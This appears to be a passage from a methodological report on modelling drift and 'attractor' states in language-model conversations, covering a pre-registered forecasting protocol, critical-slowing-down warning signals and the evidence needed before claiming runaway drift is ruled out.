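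3. **Forecast later turns.** Every conversation starts open, so the share looping at turn t is ⅔·(1 − 0.94^(t−1)). This is 46% at turn 20 and 65% at turn 60. The researchers then run 400 fresh conversations to turn 60.

4. **Push.** About 216 of those 400 should be open at turn 20. The researchers copy them, replace the last message with a looping one and continue for five turns. The chain predicts that 91% of the pushed copies and 18% of the originals will be looping at turn 25, a gap of 73 points.

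5. **Change one condition.** Either copy may now end the conversation. A further 200 conversations, cut off at turn 6, show how often this happens, say with probability 0.10 per open turn. If the option to leave doesn't alter the 0.04, the share that starts looping before anyone leaves will be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10), or 29%. The researchers test this on 300 new conversations.

| Test | Forecast | Reject the chain if the result is outside | Null model |
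|---|---|---|---|
| Share looping at turn 60 | 65% | 56–74% | 46% (no change after turn 20) |
| Gap five turns after the push | 73 points | 65–82 points | 0 (the label is only a symptom) |
| Share that loops before anyone leaves | 29% | 20–37% | 91% (the same as when nobody can leave) |

The intervals follow from the sample sizes. For the first test, the fitting data should contain about 336 moves into looping and only 60 out of it, which gives the forecast a standard error of 2.85 points. The observed share among 400 conversations has a standard error of 2.4 points. The combined standard error is 3.7 points. Multiplying this by 2.39 instead of the usual 1.96 keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a correct chain in at least one of the three tests to about 5%.

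With these numbers, the first test has an 80% chance of detecting an error of 12 points. It can also distinguish the chain from a rival model in which half of all conversations never loop and the other half never stop looping once they start. This rival, fitted to the same 46% at turn 20, predicts that 50% of conversations will be looping at turn 60. If the rival is correct, the test will reject the chain about 94% of the time.

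The chain fails if any result falls outside its interval. The verdict is "cannot answer" if a second labelling method leads to a different decision, or if the fitting data contain fewer than 30 moves out of looping, which would make the forecast too vague. The chain must also be compared with a simpler forecast that uses equal compute. The 12,000 turns used for fitting would be enough to run 200 conversations to turn 60, and using their share as the forecast would give a standard error of 3.4 points, only slightly larger than the chain's 2.85. The second and third tests therefore have to provide most of the evidence that the chain is worth using.

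The whole protocol takes about 43,000 model calls, almost exactly as many as Qian made for $138.76. Self-play would cost more because, at 200 tokens a turn, the model would have to process about eleven times as much input text.

### Slower recovery before a switch

Dynamical models also make a prediction that a table of base rates can't. If a slow change is about to destroy an attractor, conversations should recover from small disturbances more and more slowly. This is called critical slowing down. The curved map from the start of the report shows why, with a constant a added:

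x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) − 0.5·x(t)³ + a.

With a = 0, the attractors are at 1 and −1. A slow fall in a could represent a user becoming steadily more irritable. Near the upper attractor, the map's slope s is the fraction of a small push that remains after each turn, and also the correlation between successive turns.

| a | Upper attractor | Slope s | Half-life of a push, in turns | Spread of random variation, relative to a = 0 |
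|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −0.10 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| −0.17 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| −0.19 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 7.0 | 2.4 |

Just beyond a = −0.19, the upper attractor disappears and the conversation drops to about −1.15. As a approaches that value, the warning signs are slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance. They appear only if a changes slowly compared with the recovery time. One shocking message can move a conversation to the other attractor without warning.

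Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on language models in *Human Values Matter*. They simulated communities of GPT-4o agents that worked, cooperated, attacked one another, and died if they didn't have enough resources. In some communities, they suppressed one value in about half of the agents. They estimated how far the stable population was above the level at which a community collapses, and measured the population's day-to-day autocorrelation. The last column converts their autocorrelations into half-lives.

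| Value suppressed | Distance from the tipping level (agents) | Autocorrelation | Implied half-life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

The order matches the theory's prediction, but this isn't yet a test of early warning. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions using only runs that did not collapse, and didn't follow any community towards a switch. Both measures also come from the same simulations. The runs started with 3 to 33 agents, so a slow climb or decline to the stable level would raise the autocorrelation even with no tipping point nearby.

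Evidence from human conversations is mixed. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, studied 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, 389 of which ended in a personal attack. The theory predicts that variance rises before an attack. The variance of the study's main measure, the difference in the emotions that two speakers attach to the same words, instead fell in both groups, and faster before attacks. Litchiowong suggests that it peaks earlier and drops as the conversation settles into its new state. That may be true, but a theory that allows both a rise and a fall must specify the timing in advance. The autocorrelation of another measure, the difference in vocabulary, did rise before attacks. Adding warning signals to a classifier raised its AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from about 0.55 to 0.63. In 1,169 Reddit discussions, the main measure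 no longer separated the two groups.

Other sciences have used these signals for longer, with many disappointments. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that they failed to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies, and cites work on false predictions of abrupt sea-ice loss and on the signals' limited use for lakes. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) proves that the signals can appear far from any tipping point in systems where small disturbances grow for a while before they decay, and supports this with brain recordings from epilepsy patients. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that a measurement can also miss real slowing until very late if it doesn't line up with the direction in which the system is losing stability. A toxicity score, for example, could easily miss a conversation's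 slide into mysticism.

*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) found slowing in 88.2% of students before they left a course. But even with a high detection rate, most alarms can be false if switches are rare. For example, if 10% of conversations switch, and a monitor flags 88% of those and 30% of the rest, about three out of four alarms are false.

Language models allow a better test than bees or lakes do. Twenty turns of a single conversation are too few to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.7 from one of 0.9 with any confidence, but an experimenter can copy the transcript at turns 10, 20 and 30, perturb each copy slightly, and run hundreds of rollouts to measure how long recovery takes. The prediction fails if recovery is no slower at turn 30 than at turn 10 in conversations that later switch, or if it slows just as much in conversations that don't.

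### Is forecasting the right standard?

One could object that these requirements are too demanding for a young field. Dongre and colleagues describe drift as a process with an equilibrium that researchers can estimate and influence, and even a rough account like this might suggest where to intervene. One reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states* defended its long catalogue of endings by arguing that Francis Bacon also collected many observations about heat before attempting a theory. Biologists also learnt a great deal from classifying species before they could predict anything about them.

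This is a good defence of collecting transcripts, but a weaker one of describing them in dynamical terms, because those terms imply predictions. "Most of these conversations ended in emojis" describes what happened. "Emojis are an attractor" also implies that conversations from many other openings will end there and stay there. Someone who doesn't want to make those predictions can say "common ending" and still describe the same result. The standard for using dynamical vocabulary can therefore be modest. It would require stating which openings were sampled, what share of conversations reached the ending and how long they stayed there, and having a second person apply the label to new transcripts with similar results.

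A dynamical model doesn't need accurate forecasts to suggest useful interventions. A wrong theory can lead to a useful idea, and a randomised comparison can establish that the idea works. The theory deserves credit only if people wouldn't have tried the idea anyway, which rules out reminding a language model of its instructions. A better candidate comes from Litchiowong's equations, which imply that once two speakers have stopped repairing misunderstandings, bringing the strain back to just below the level that caused the breakdown won't restart repair. With one set of constants, repair collapses when the strain reaches 1.14 and returns only when it falls to 0.86. If this carried over to language models, intervening early would take much less effort than intervening late, and an experiment could compare the two.

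Qian's agents are a cautionary example. At one setting, raising the control bonus from 6 to 6.5 had no effect, while lowering g from 0.7 to 0.2 sent all eight runs to the target. The attractor picture suggests this kind of intervention, which changes which state the runs end in, but so does a simple comparison of the two payouts, since 12 × 0.2 is only 2.4, less than the bonus.

Ruling out runaway drift is the most demanding of the three uses because it requires a claim about every future conversation of some kind, and people who accept that claim may stop watching for drift. Eight turns in which drift stays bounded can't support it, and neither can an equilibrium fitted to those turns. Changing the set-up can also bring the runaway behaviour back. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had large populations of agents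 recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, their choices ran away to extreme and unpredictable results, and they corrected themselves less than people do.

A claim that conversations are safe from runaway drift therefore has to specify the set-up, the number of turns and the level of drift that counts as runaway. It also needs enough independent conversations. By the earlier calculation for rare outcomes, 300 runs of 200 turns without runaway drift would put its rate below about 1% for that set-up and length. Extending the claim to turn 1,000, or to agents that can see one another's choices, requires a dynamical model that has already made accurate forecasts of that kind.
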